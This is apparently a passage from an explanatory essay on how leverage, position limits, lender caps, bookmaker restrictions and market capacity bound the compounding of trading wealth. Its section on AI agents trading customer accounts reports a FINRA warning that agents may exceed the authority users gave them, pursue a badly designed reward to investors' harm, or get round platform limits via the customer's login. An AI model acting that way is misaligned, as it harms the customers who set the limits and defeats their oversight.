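A firm that keeps its profit compounds in a similar way. Its sustainable growth rate is the fastest it can grow without issuing new shares or raising its ratio of debt to equity:

sustainable growth = return on equity × share of profit retained.

If a firm begins the year with $10 million of equity, earns 18% on it and keeps two thirds of the profit, its equity rises by $1.2 million, or 12%. If it keeps the same ratio of debt to equity, its assets can also rise by 12%.

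Debt affects the rate through the return on equity. Suppose the firm's assets earn a return of a before interest, its debt costs i, and it owes k dollars for each dollar of equity. Leaving tax aside,

return on equity = a + k(a − i) = i + (1 + k)(a − i).

Leverage L is 1 + k, so this expression has the same form as r + L·m for the trading account, with the return on assets above the cost of debt replacing the edge, m. A covenant that limits k corresponds to the proportional cap.

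A firm whose assets earn 12% has a 12% return on equity if it has no debt. If it can borrow at 6% and a covenant allows one dollar of debt per dollar of equity, borrowing up to the limit raises that return to 18%. Starting with $10 million of equity and keeping all its profit, the firm has $31 million of equity after ten years without debt, or $52 million if it always borrows up to the limit. By then the covenant allows $52 million of debt, up from $10 million at the start. A limit on debt as a multiple of earnings works the same way as long as earnings keep pace with assets.

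Debt makes bad years worse for a firm, as it does for a trading account. If the return on assets drops to 2% for a year, the firm without debt earns 2% on its equity, while the firm with debt loses 2%.

The share of profit retained matters as much as the return. The firm earning 18% grows at 9% a year if it pays out half its profit, and does not grow at all if it pays out everything. The covenant does not control that choice, and neither the return nor the share retained puts a dollar limit on the firm's size.

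### Average accounts and typical accounts

A common objection to arguments about compounding is that average returns can hide what happens to most people. Peters gives an example with an average return of 5% a year and volatility of 45%. Average wealth across very many accounts grows at 5% a year, but a single account followed for long enough shrinks at about 5% a year, because volatility lowers its growth rate by about 10 percentage points. A few lucky accounts grow enough to raise the average while most of the others decline.

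The average and median outcomes can differ widely, as the modest account at 4x shows. Its average return is 27% a year, so after ten years $10,000 has grown to an average of about $149,000, but the median balance is about $6,100. Around 58% of accounts have lost money, and only one in ten has done as well as the average.

Peters warns that the average return keeps rising with leverage, so a trader who judges by that average will want as much leverage as possible. This is a good reason to doubt a fund's forecast of its average wealth, but it doesn't weaken the argument about caps, because g already measures growth along the typical path.

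Not everyone should want the highest typical growth either. Pirvu and Žitković recall that the economist Paul Samuelson argued against Kelly betting in a 1979 paper, warning that even over many bets "you can lose real big". *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) also notes that the rule does not suit every investor, even in the long run. A cautious trader will use less than the Kelly leverage, so the account will grow more slowly, but its growth rate still won't depend on its size.

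### An edge the trader has to estimate

Traders don't know their edge and must estimate it from past results. Mistakes are costly because Kelly leverage depends directly on the estimate. With volatility of 20%, a trader who believes the edge is 6% when it is really 3% will choose 1.5x leverage, twice the optimal 0.75x. The account therefore grows at only 3%, the same as cash.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) works out how large the correction should be. Suppose a trader draws a strategy from a pool in which true edges vary around zero. The trader should multiply the Kelly leverage by

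variance of true edges / (variance of true edges + variance of the estimation error).

If the errors in the estimates vary as much as the true edges do, this fraction is one half, the "half-Kelly" that many traders already use. The paper treats half-Kelly as the most a researcher should bet after testing as many strategies as the data can support.

Markov derives half-Kelly differently, by subtracting a penalty for unpredictable results from the growth rate. For the S&P 500 figures, this reduces leverage from about 2.7x to 1.3x. Markov also finds that an uncertain edge calls for less leverage over a longer horizon. A mistake about the edge repeats every year, so over time its effect on the spread of results grows faster than that of good and bad years, which partly cancel out.

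Half the Kelly leverage still gives three quarters of the growth above the interest rate that full Kelly leverage gives. For the modest account, that means 6.4% a year instead of 7.5%.

Uncertainty matters to the claim because the trader may have no edge at all. With volatility of 20%, it takes about 44 years of results for a 6% edge to be two standard errors above zero, and about one year for the strong edge. A trader with a small edge may therefore never be sure of it, while the accounts that could grow fastest are also those whose edge would be detectable soonest, provided it lasts.

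### Sudden large losses

The growth formula treats returns as many small moves, with time to adjust the position in between, but real prices sometimes jump. *On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) describes a bet with a 95% chance of gaining 15% and a 5% chance of losing 95%. The formula for L*, which divides average return by variance, gives leverage of 1.65x for this bet. At that leverage, a single loss would take more than all the equity. The account grows fastest at 0.67x, by about 4% a bet, and even at 1x it would shrink by 1.7% a bet.

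Even at the optimum, the expected largest drop from a previous peak is about 90%. Limiting that expected drop to 20% would require cutting the bet to around 0.1x, and growth would then be a little under 1% a bet.

At leverage L, a sudden price fall of 1/L wipes out the trader's equity, and the lender loses money on any fall beyond that. Vlasiuk (2025), in *Lévy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals*, shows that if a fall of more than 1/L has any chance of happening before the trader can adjust, the expected growth rate at that leverage is minus infinity. However small the yearly chance of such a fall, a trader who stays at that leverage forever will eventually experience one.

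This objection changes the claim. An account that can be ruined has only some probability of reaching each level, rather than a guarantee of eventually passing them all. Suppose the strong account at 4x faces a 2% chance each year of a jump that wipes it out. About 27% of such accounts would fail before reaching $1 billion.

The risk of ruin still doesn't limit how large an account can grow, because it doesn't rise with the account's size. Each tenfold increase takes about three years and carries a 6% chance of ruin, whether it starts from $10,000 or $100 million. A trader can also reduce the risk by borrowing less as the account grows. At 1x leverage, the account is wiped out only if an investment loses its entire value, and the strong edge still turns $10,000 into $1 billion in about 51 years.

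## Limits that do not grow with the account

If an account's equity doubles and nothing else changes, its buying power under a margin requirement also doubles, because that limit is proportional to equity. A fixed cap, such as 1,200 corn contracts, stays the same however much the trader is worth.

A fixed cap on positions slows growth as the account gets larger. If a trader may hold at most C dollars of an investment, leverage can't exceed C/E, which falls as equity rises. Leaving out the drag from volatility, the growth rate is

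r + m × C/E.

Suppose the account with the 20% edge may hold no more than $24 million of its one profitable investment, and earns 3% interest on its equity as before. It grows at about 23% a year with $24 million of equity, 5% with $240 million, and 3.2% with $2.4 billion. The edge adds $4.8 million a year in all three cases, which is a smaller fraction of a larger account. The account still earns interest on all its equity, so even this cap sets no maximum on its wealth.

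### Position limits in futures

A futures contract commits its buyer and seller to trade a set amount of something at a set price on a later date. Speculative position limits cap how many contracts one trader may hold. According to the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives*, federal limits cover 25 commodity contracts that end in physical delivery. The exchanges set limits for other products.

These limits exist to prevent manipulation. A trader who has bought more corn for delivery than the sellers can find could make them pay almost any price to get out of their contracts. The CFTC therefore wants the tightest limits in the spot month, when the contract comes due, and expects exchanges to base them on the supply available for delivery rather than on the trader's wealth.

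CME Group's *Effective Dates for Spot Month Position Limits* (2026) lists the limits for September 2026 contracts on the company's exchanges. The corn limit is 1,200 contracts of 5,000 bushels each, worth $24 million at $4 a bushel, the figure in the example above. A trader may hold up to 6,000 gold contracts but only 50 palladium contracts. The crude oil limit drops from 6,000 contracts to 4,000 over three days as delivery approaches. Limits are much looser earlier in a contract's life. CME Group's *Position Limits and Accountability Levels* (2025) lists a single-month corn limit of 57,800 contracts, worth about $1.2 billion at the same price.

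CME applies its position limits to contracts bought minus contracts sold, during the day as well as at the close. Orders that have not yet traded don't count, so a position limit doesn't restrict the flow of orders. Exchanges have other powers for that. For example, the rulebook of Bitnomial, a US derivatives exchange, allows it to limit the number and size of a trader's orders and how many messages the trader sends in a given time.

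In some markets, exchanges use accountability levels instead of hard limits. A trader may exceed an accountability level without breaking any rule, but the exchange can then ask about the position and the strategy behind it. CME treats anyone above the level as having agreed to stop adding to the position, or to reduce it, if CME orders it. The CFTC considers hard limits unnecessary for major currencies and other financial products with very large cash markets. A very rich account therefore often has the most room for large positions in these markets.

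Breaking a hard limit is an offence even if unintentional, according to *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by FIA, the futures industry's trade association. In 2024 the CFTC fined a commodity marketing firm $1.5 million for exceeding a 2,000-contract natural gas limit and failing to monitor its positions properly. Small breaches bring penalties too. In 2025 the exchange operator ICE fined a trading firm $20,000 for exceeding its limit within a single day, and took back the $6,729 profit.

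Businesses can get permission to exceed the limits when they use futures to offset a risk they already have. A grain company that stores more corn may sell more futures against it, up to the amount of corn it is exposed to. The limit does grow with that company's business, although the exchange must approve the exemption and review it every year.

### How regulators count several accounts as one

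A trader can't escape a position limit by opening more accounts. CME adds together all the accounts that a person controls or owns at least 10% of. It also treats people who trade under an agreement, even an unspoken one, as a single trader. The CFTC counts a partnership's whole position against any partner with a 10% interest. If the limit is 1,200 corn contracts, someone who owns a tenth of a partnership holding 1,000 may hold only 200 more elsewhere.

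To apply these rules, an exchange needs to see the positions a trader holds at several clearing firms, the companies that guarantee customers' trades. CME Group's *Position Limits Position Accountability Levels* explains that a trader whose combined positions at these firms exceed a level loses the right to keep those positions confidential.

Some positions under common ownership or control are not counted together. A company that owns another trading firm can count its positions separately from that firm's if the two trade independently, share no staff who control trading, and do not know each other's decisions. A CFTC regulation also requires anyone who controls several accounts with substantially identical strategies to add their positions together, but since 2019 the agency's staff have declined to enforce this requirement unless the person is deliberately evading the limits.

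A trader can hold a larger total position in natural gas by using more exchanges. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 150* (2021), a single 2,000-contract limit covers physically delivered contracts across all exchanges. Cash-settled contracts have a separate 2,000-contract limit on each exchange, and equivalent private swaps have another 2,000-contract limit. A trader who used three exchanges could hold 10,000 contracts in the same direction: 2,000 physically delivered, 6,000 cash-settled, and 2,000 in swaps.

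### Limits at brokers and banks

The SEC's Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one. The broker must set credit or capital thresholds in advance, and its systems must block any order that would exceed them, or that appears to be a mistake, before it reaches the market. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so neither customers nor their trading software can loosen them.

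In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC found in 2013 that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but hadn't linked that account to automatic controls on the firm's overall exposure.

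The rule contains no dollar figure, so each broker chooses its own. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) criticises firms that set thresholds unreasonable for their business. A summary by the consultancy ACA Group, *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*, advises brokers to document any changes to the controls during the day.

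The threshold is a fixed cap on any given day, but a broker that earns interest and fees from a customer has good reason to raise it when the customer's equity doubles. Over a few years, the threshold may rise with the account almost as a margin limit does.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose standards most large economies follow, caps what a bank can lend to one borrower at 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profit. Companies under common control count as one borrower, and a bank must report any breach to its supervisor at once.

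A bank with $40 billion of Tier 1 capital may have up to $10 billion at risk with one hedge fund. The limit is proportional to the bank's capital, so it rises to $20 billion if that capital doubles but stays at $10 billion if only the fund's equity doubles. A fund that has used up its limit at one bank can still borrow from another, and five banks of this size could together have $50 billion at risk with it. Archegos, for example, had several lenders.

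Extra margin for concentrated positions falls between the two types of cap. FINRA's Rule 4210 requires brokers to demand substantial additional margin when a position is too large to sell promptly. Suppose an account has $1 million of equity and a 25% margin requirement, so it can hold $4 million of one company's shares. By the time its equity reaches $100 million, a $400 million position would take days to sell, so the broker raises the requirement to 50%. The account can then hold only $200 million of the shares, which is fifty times its original limit, although its equity has grown a hundredfold.

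If the customer spreads the same money over many companies, the broker has less reason to ask for extra margin. Even a 100% margin requirement would only stop the customer from borrowing.

### Bookmakers and funded-trader programmes

A bookmaker pays winning customers out of its own money, so it has a reason to restrict them. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) includes an analysis of how operators do this.

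The regulator asked the operators for each customer's stake factor, which is the share of the standard maximum bet that the customer may place. It compared this with how often the customer "beat the closing line", meaning bet at better odds than were available when betting closed. Customers who do this regularly probably know something that the bookmaker doesn't.

Operators were more likely to lower the limits of customers who consistently beat the closing line, and to raise the limits of those who did not. On average, they had restricted 0.64% of accounts by December 2024. About 70% of the restricted accounts could bet less than a quarter of the standard maximum, and 12.7% could bet less than 1% of it. If the standard maximum is $1,000, a customer in that last group is limited to bets of less than $10, even with a million dollars in the account.

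The analysis covered only the link between limits and closing odds, so other factors may also have influenced the operators. When the regulator checked the same accounts six months later, most limits had not changed, even where the customer's results had changed substantially, so a bettor who stops winning may not get the old limit back.

Of the limits described here, this one works most directly against profit, because a bettor's success can shrink it. Moving to another bookmaker helps only a little, since each has the same reason to restrict winners. The seven operators in Massachusetts are still allowed to impose restrictions, but since June 2026 they have had to tell customers about a new one within 48 hours and explain it, according to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*.

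Exchanges have no such reason to turn winners away, because they match customers with each other and collect a fee whoever wins. A successful trader who trades more pays them more in fees. *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that a consultant told the Massachusetts regulator that the best remedy for limits on bettors was to admit betting exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers that accept skilled bettors. A winner on an exchange still needs someone willing to take the other side of each trade, and large orders push the price against whoever places them.

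Funded-trader programmes put a dollar maximum on a successful account. The company supplies the account, and the trader keeps some or all of the profit. At The Funded Way, a trader who makes 10% may withdraw the profit or leave it in as protection against losses. If the trader leaves it in, the company doubles the account. Six doublings would take a $25,000 account to $1.6 million. A seventh would take it to $3.2 million, but the company caps accounts at $3 million.

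Until then, the account grows faster than under an ordinary margin rule, because a 10% gain on its positions doubles it. At the maximum, each further 10% gain earns $300,000, so the gains no longer compound. The trader's wealth can still compound elsewhere, since the maximum doesn't prevent the trader from withdrawing the profit and investing it through an ordinary broker.

### Accounts opened to AI agents

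In 2026 several brokers and cryptocurrency platforms began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that Coinbase for Agents, which launched in June, lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and make payments within limits the customer sets. The German broker Scalable Capital has since let AI assistants analyse portfolios and initiate trades on its platform. Common restrictions include caps on order size, a ban on withdrawals or leveraged trades, and a requirement that the customer approve any sale of long-term holdings.

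Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compares the safeguards at five platforms. Coinbase puts the agent's money in an isolated sub-account, where the customer sets a capital limit, the assets the agent may trade, and the maximum trade size. Robinhood also uses a separate account and notifies the customer of every trade, but it does not supervise the agents that customers connect. All five platforms leave the risk of a bad investment decision with the customer.

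Such limits can prevent costly mistakes. In February 2026 a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, which an OpenAI employee had built a few days earlier and given $50,000, tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent everything it held, which the bot reported was about $250,000. The bot wasn't connected to a brokerage account, but a cap on the size of each payment would have blocked the transfer.

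A cap on trade size limits each order, but an agent can still make many small trades. The effect of a capital limit depends on whether it counts profit. Suppose a customer allows the agent $10,000. If the platform counts only money paid in, the account can grow to any size. If the platform counts the whole balance and moves anything above $10,000 out of the agent's reach, the agent's balance in that account is capped at $10,000, though the customer's wealth can keep growing.

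Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article for FINRA, warns that agents may act beyond the authority their users gave them or meant to give them. The article adds that a badly designed reward, the measure of success an agent learns to pursue, could lead to decisions that harm investors or markets, and that an agent's many steps of reasoning can be hard to trace afterwards. Merely instructing the agent to stay within a limit gives little protection against these risks. A limit that the platform's systems enforce is stronger, as long as the agent cannot use the customer's login to change it.

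The customer can raise a fixed cap at any time, and profit gives them a reason to. Someone who gave an agent $1,000 and watched it make steady gains would probably want it to manage more. If the customer raises the cap after every good year, it grows with the account much as a proportional cap does, but in steps.

### Spreading across many limits

Most of these caps apply to one market, order, account or lender, so a trader can often keep growing their wealth by using more than one. The account with a $24 million limit on one investment grew at only 5% a year once it reached $240 million. If the trader had the same edge in ten such investments, each with its own limit, they could invest the whole $240 million and the account would again grow at about 23% a year.

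CME's notice for September 2026 lists 29 products with separate spot-month limits. Five of the Treasury bond and note contracts each cover $100,000 of government debt, and their limits together allow a position of $48.5 billion.

Spreading into other markets works only if the trader also has an edge there. The best forecaster of harvests may know nothing useful about Treasury bonds, so the corn limit caps what that skill can earn. The fixed limits across all markets also add up to a finite total. But the trader can put the profit into shares, property or private companies, which have no general position limit. Earning an ordinary return on these takes no special skill, so the wealth keeps growing, though more slowly.

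A cap on total wealth would therefore have to count everything a person owns, at every broker and bank and in every country, and subtract what the person owes. It would need rules for holdings in companies, trusts and partnerships, and the CFTC's 10% test could be a starting point for them. It would also need a way to value assets that rarely trade, such as the Anthropic shares that Situational Awareness offered at a 20% discount.

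US regulators already add up some activity across accounts. Holland & Knight's *Checkpoints* (2021), a law firm's guide, says people must report to the SEC if their trades, across all the accounts they manage, reach $20 million or two million shares in a day, or ten times either amount in a month. The requirement is based on trading rather than wealth, and it doesn't make anyone stop trading when they reach a threshold.

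AI agents would make it harder to decide which accounts to count together. The futures rules group accounts by who owns or controls them. If a thousand unconnected customers each used a copy of the same model, regulators would probably treat them as a thousand traders, even if the copies made nearly identical decisions. A cap meant to restrain the model would have to apply to all those accounts combined.

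Each of the limits in the table counts something much narrower than total wealth.

| Limit | Who sets it | What it restricts | If the trader's equity doubles | Who can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures position limit | CFTC or exchange | Position: net contracts in one product | No change | CFTC or exchange, which also grant hedging exemptions |
| Accountability level | Exchange | Position: net contracts in one product | No change | Exchange; traders may exceed it until told to stop |
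| Market Access Rule threshold | Broker | Order flow: orders through one broker | No change until the broker resets it | Broker |
| Single-borrower limit | Bank regulators | Credit: one bank's exposure to one borrower | No change; it rises with the bank's capital | Regulators, or the bank by adding capital |
| Concentration margin | Broker, under FINRA rules | Credit: borrowing against one large position | Rises, but may not double | Broker |
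| Bookmaker's limit | Bookmaker | Order flow: size of each bet | No change, and may fall after wins | Bookmaker |
| Funded-trader maximum | Programme company | Account size at one company | No change at the maximum | Programme company |
| AI agent limits | Customer | Capital, assets and trade size in one account | No change until the customer resets them | Customer |

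## Market capacity: when growth stops paying

A trader who buys a lot of an asset pushes its price up before finishing the purchase, and one who sells a lot pushes it down. This price impact costs a larger percentage of the trade as the trade gets bigger, and at some size it wipes out the trader's expected profit. The market sets this limit, not a regulator or broker, so no one can grant an exemption from it.

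Capacity is the amount of money beyond which a strategy earns no more profit by growing. It is finite only when the cost per dollar traded rises with the size of the trade. As *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) explains, ordinary commissions don't limit capacity. If every dollar traded costs the same, a strategy that makes money on $1,000 makes a million times as much on $1 billion.

### The square-root law

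Traders usually split a large order into many small ones and spread them over hours or days. Let Q be the value of the whole order, V the value that the market trades in a day, and s the daily (not yearly) volatility of the price. Between the first small trade and the last, the price moves on average by roughly

price impact = s × √(Q / V).

In a market with 2% daily volatility, an order worth 1% of the day's trading moves the price by about 0.2%. An order four times as large moves it by 0.4%. The trader then pays twice the percentage on four times the money, so the larger order costs eight times as much in dollars.

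*Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) suggests why the price move follows a square root. Few people are willing to sell just above the current price, and more are willing to sell at higher prices. If the amount on offer at each price grows in proportion to its distance from the current one, a buyer must buy an amount proportional to x² to move the price by x, so the price move is proportional to the square root of the amount bought.

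Trading more slowly doesn't seem to reduce price impact much. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth write in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) that two orders of the same size have essentially the same impact even if one makes up 1% of the market's trading while it lasts and the other only 0.1%. They call the law one of the most robust regularities in the study of trading, but consider its explanation unsettled. Models based on thin supply near the current price produce the law only for orders that take up a large share of trading, whereas researchers usually observe it at smaller shares.

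### Tests in Tokyo and New York

The best recent test is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024). Most earlier studies used the orders of a single fund or broker, which might not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa had records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, with identifiers that let them follow each trader. They treated each run of purchases or sales by the same trader as one large order of size Q, and estimated the power of Q with which impact grows. This power is 0.5 for a square root and 1 for a straight line.

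Across 2,299 estimates, the average power was 0.489 and the standard deviation was 0.071. The exchange changed its trading system in 2015, so a stock that traded both before and after counts twice. To check whether the spread reflected real differences between stocks, Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices that obeyed the square-root law exactly. Their simulation gave the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062, so sampling error explains nearly all of the spread. The average for 1,293 individual traders was 0.493, despite their different strategies. The multiplier in front of the square root averaged 0.84 across stocks, close to the 1 in the formula above.

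Sato and Kanazawa limit their claim of universality to Tokyo, and the square-root law fits US data less well. In *Beyond the square root*, Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues (2014) studied almost seven million orders that institutions placed in US shares between 2007 and 2009. A square root fitted well only across a roughly hundredfold range of order sizes, while a logarithm fitted across an almost 100,000-fold range. A logarithm rises more slowly at large sizes, so large orders would be cheaper than the square-root law predicts, but their percentage cost would still rise with size.

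*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for Apple. It reconstructed large orders from 178 days of anonymous Nasdaq records and found that a square root fitted better than a logarithm or a straight line. However, the multiplier was only 0.34 once corrected for bias. *Co-impact* (2018) found that the law does not hold for orders below about 0.1% of daily volume, but this matters little for capacity, which depends on large orders.

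### The most profitable order

Suppose a trader correctly expects a price to rise by e, before any impact from the trader's own order. If the order pays the full price impact on every dollar, its profit is

profit = Q × (e − s × √(Q / V)).

Profit stops rising when e equals 1.5 × s × √(Q/V). Solving for Q gives the best order and the profit on it:

best order = (4/9) × (e/s)² × V

maximum profit = (4/27) × e³ × V / s².

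With an edge of 1%, daily volatility of 2% and daily volume of $1 billion, the results are:

| Order | Price impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.20% | $80,000 |
| $50 million | 0.45% | $276,000 |
| $111 million | 0.67% | $370,000 |
| $200 million | 0.89% | $211,000 |
| $250 million | 1.00% | $0 |
| $400 million | 1.26% | loss of $1.06 million |

Neither formula includes the trader's wealth, so traders with $200 million and $200 billion should both buy $111 million, and each makes about $370,000.

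The maximum profit is proportional to the cube of the edge, so even a small loss of skill reduces it considerably. If the edge is 0.5% instead of 1%, the best order falls to $28 million and the profit on it to about $46,000, one eighth of the profit at 1%. Trading volume matters less because the maximum profit is only proportional to it. A market that trades ten times as much supports an order ten times as large and ten times the profit.

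At the most profitable size, price impact equals two thirds of the edge. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) derives the same fraction and shows that it doesn't depend on the multiplier in front of the square root. A trader who wrongly assumes that impact grows linearly with size will trade too little, stopping when impact reaches half the edge.

The dollar amounts are much less certain than the fraction. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (Kurth, Eisler and colleagues, 2026) calculates that someone who buys at a steady pace pays, on average, two thirds of the final price move, because the early purchases are cheaper. That would raise the best order to $250 million and the profit to $833,000. If the trader then has to sell at the same percentage cost, the best order is about $62 million and the profit is $208,000. With the Apple multiplier of 0.34, the original formula gives a best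 order of almost a full day's trading.

Bouchaud and colleagues note that researchers typically observe the law for orders up to about 10% of daily volume, so even the $111 million order is at the limit of the evidence. But profit has a maximum under any cost curve where the percentage cost keeps rising with order size until it exceeds the edge.

### From exponential to linear growth

Suppose an account starts with $1 million, doesn't borrow, and finds one such opportunity every trading day. Leaving out interest on spare cash, its growth looks like this:

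| Equity | Best position | Daily profit | Daily profit as a share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $9,400 | 0.94% |
| $10 million | $10 million | $80,000 | 0.80% |
| $111 million | $111 million | $370,000 | 0.33% |
| $1 billion | $111 million | $370,000 | 0.037% |
| $10 billion | $111 million | $370,000 | 0.0037% |

The account's growth is close to exponential while it is small, and linear once its equity passes $111 million. The account takes about 680 trading days, a little under three years, to multiply its equity by 111. Over the next 680 days it gains $252 million, which multiplies its equity by only 3.3. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion takes almost 11 years, and from $10 billion to $20 billion more than a century.

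With 2x leverage, the account could take the $111 million position when it had only $56 million of equity. Any further buying power would be useless for this strategy, so a looser leverage cap lets the account reach the linear stage sooner but doesn't raise the ceiling.

*Forecast-to-Fill* (2025) subtracts a price-impact cost from the growth rate of a gold futures strategy. The cost is proportional to L^1.5, where L is leverage. Under the square-root law, it equals s × √(E/V) × L^1.5 per dollar of equity, E. The earlier growth formula didn't depend on equity, but this cost does, so the growth-optimal leverage falls as the account grows. The paper finds that the gold strategy can expand at a scale below $1 billion, but doesn't claim an exact ceiling.

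*Factor Models for Alpha Streams* also shows that capacity is higher for strategies that trade less often. A trader who buys $111 million of shares every day and holds each purchase for 50 trading days has $5.6 billion invested. If each purchase earns its 1% only once, though, holding longer increases the amount invested but not the profit, which is still $370,000 a day.

### Medallion

The best-known example of a ceiling on a very profitable strategy is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982. According to The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry*, Medallion had made $100 billion in trading profits since 1988, mostly for the firm's own employees. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the fund had no losing year before fees between 1988 and 2018.

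The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated a compound return of 63.3% a year before fees over that period. At that rate, $100 would grow to about $400 million in 31 years. The more familiar 66% is the simple average of the yearly returns, which doesn't account for how volatility reduces compound growth.

Renaissance kept the fund near $10 billion and paid out its profit every year. If the fund had instead reinvested all its profit and continued to earn 63.3% a year, it would have grown to about $180 trillion in 20 years, close to six times the yearly output of the US economy. No trading strategy could earn that rate on that much money, so limited market capacity would have stopped the compounding well before then.

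A fund that stays at $10 billion and earns 63.3% makes $6.3 billion a year, so it needs about 16 years to make $100 billion. If it could retain its profit and keep the same return, it would need less than five.

The employees who received Medallion's payouts would have found it very hard to earn 63% a year anywhere else. They would have had a strong reason to leave their profit in the fund if it could have earned anything like that on a larger sum. The payouts therefore suggest that Medallion had reached its capacity, but they don't prove it, since owners may want cash for other reasons.

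### Funds that give money back

Large hedge funds also return money to outside investors, even though they usually earn fees on what they manage. Hedgeweek's *Citadel to return $3.5bn to investors after flagship gains 15.3%* reports that Citadel plans to pay out about half of its investors' net profit for 2026. The firm returned about $33 billion between 2017 and 2025 and managed about $78 billion in November 2026. Another large manager, Balyasny, closed its main fund to new money that month, according to Hedgeweek's *Balyasny closes flagship fund to new capital*.

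D.E. Shaw's largest fund made 18% in 2024, and its second largest made 36%. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that the firm was expected to give clients half of those profits. The firm kept its 2025 profits. Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw pauses cash returns despite double-digit gains in 2025* (2026) describes the earlier payouts as a way to keep the funds from growing too large to invest effectively, and suggests that plentiful opportunities may explain the pause. That explanation would fit the formula for the best order, since capacity rises when edges are larger or markets trade more.

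D.E. Shaw has also begun to restrict access to the strategies with the least capacity. Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw extends redemption timelines, shutters funds* describes a new internal fund for these stock and futures strategies. Staff will provide about half the money and the firm's largest fund the rest, and outside clients can't invest in it directly. It will charge 4.5% of assets a year and 45% of profits. The fund is partly meant to keep valuable employees, and access to it would be a poor reward if the strategies could take unlimited money.

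### Why investors don't capture the skill

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, use limited capacity to explain why investors put money into funds that have done well, why those funds do not go on to beat the market, and why active managers on average do no better than an index. They show that this pattern would appear even if some managers were skilled and investors behaved sensibly, so it does not have to lead to the usual conclusion that past success was luck.

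Suppose a manager beats the index by 5% a year on a very small fund, the advantage shrinks by one percentage point for every $1 billion under management, and the fee is 1%. At $1 billion, the manager beats the index by 4%, and investors keep 3% after the fee. That attracts more money until the fund reaches $4 billion, where the manager's 1% advantage only covers the fee and investors earn the same as the index. The manager is as skilled as before and now collects $40 million a year in fees.

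The total gain from the manager's skill, though, is highest when the fund holds $2.5 billion, where an advantage of 2.5% is worth $62.5 million a year. A manager who is paid a percentage of assets has a reason to let the fund grow past that size, while someone trading their own money does not. This may be why a fund like Medallion, owned mostly by its staff, stopped growing while its returns were still very high.

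The evidence that size hurts mutual funds is mixed. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021) tested it using the star ratings that the research firm Morningstar gives to funds. Two funds with almost identical returns can fall on either side of a rating cut-off, and the one with the extra star attracts more money. If size hurts performance, that fund should do worse afterwards. In an early version of their paper, *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, they found little evidence that it did. This result weakens Berk and Green's account of mutual funds. It is weaker evidence about a fast strategy that already trades a tenth of a market's daily volume, because many mutual funds trade slowly in large companies, where an extra inflow may be small compared with capacity.

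### Customers, competitors and prices

A business reaches the same kind of ceiling when it runs out of customers willing to pay its price. Suppose a company sells scheduling software to dental clinics for $1,000 a year and spends $400 a year on each one. Of the 20,000 clinics in the country, 15,000 buy it, so the company makes a profit of $9 million a year. To win the other 5,000, it would have to cut the price to $800 for everyone. The new clinics would add $2 million in profit, but the price cut would reduce profit from the existing ones by $3 million, leaving the company with $8 million. The last dollars of an oversized order reduce a trader's total profit in the same way.

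High profits also attract imitators. If a rival copies the software and competition pushes the price down to $500, serving all 20,000 clinics would earn only $2 million, split between the two companies. A trading strategy similarly loses its edge when other traders discover it and buy first.

The company can keep its $9 million a year, but it can't use the money to sell much more of the same product. Its return on existing equity stays high while the return on each additional dollar drops towards zero. The sustainable growth formula assumes that retained profit earns as much as the equity already in the firm, so it overstates growth from this point on.

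Some firms become more profitable as they expand. Software costs little to copy, a marketplace with more sellers attracts more buyers, and patents keep imitators away for years. These advantages can let a firm grow very large before growth stops being profitable. But once a firm has sold to everyone who wants its product, its sales can grow only as fast as the number of customers and the amount they are willing to spend.

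### How far new strategies raise the ceiling

Capacity limits a single strategy or product, but its owner may have others. In the trading example, a single order of $333 million would lose about $500,000. The same money split equally among three similar markets with the same edge would make $1.1 million. Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw assets hit $125bn as quant giant expands AI capabilities* reports that D.E. Shaw's total assets grew from $98 billion to $125 billion during 2026 while its main hedge funds were closed to new investors. The firm had raised about $6 billion for its first fund led by human portfolio managers, and $30 billion of its assets were in a separate business that mainly buys investments it expects to rise.

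An AI agent that can research many markets, start businesses in new industries or buy assets to hold for decades can therefore grow larger than one that knows a single trade. But it can keep growing exponentially only if its total capacity grows exponentially too. The strong account described earlier, with 2x leverage and a growth rate of 41%, would have to double its capacity about every 20 months. Two strategies that buy the same shares at the same time share the same capacity, because their orders push the same price. Copies of an agent that make the same trade also share capacity. If a model finds the same trade for a thousand customers, the best order for all of them combined is still $111 million.

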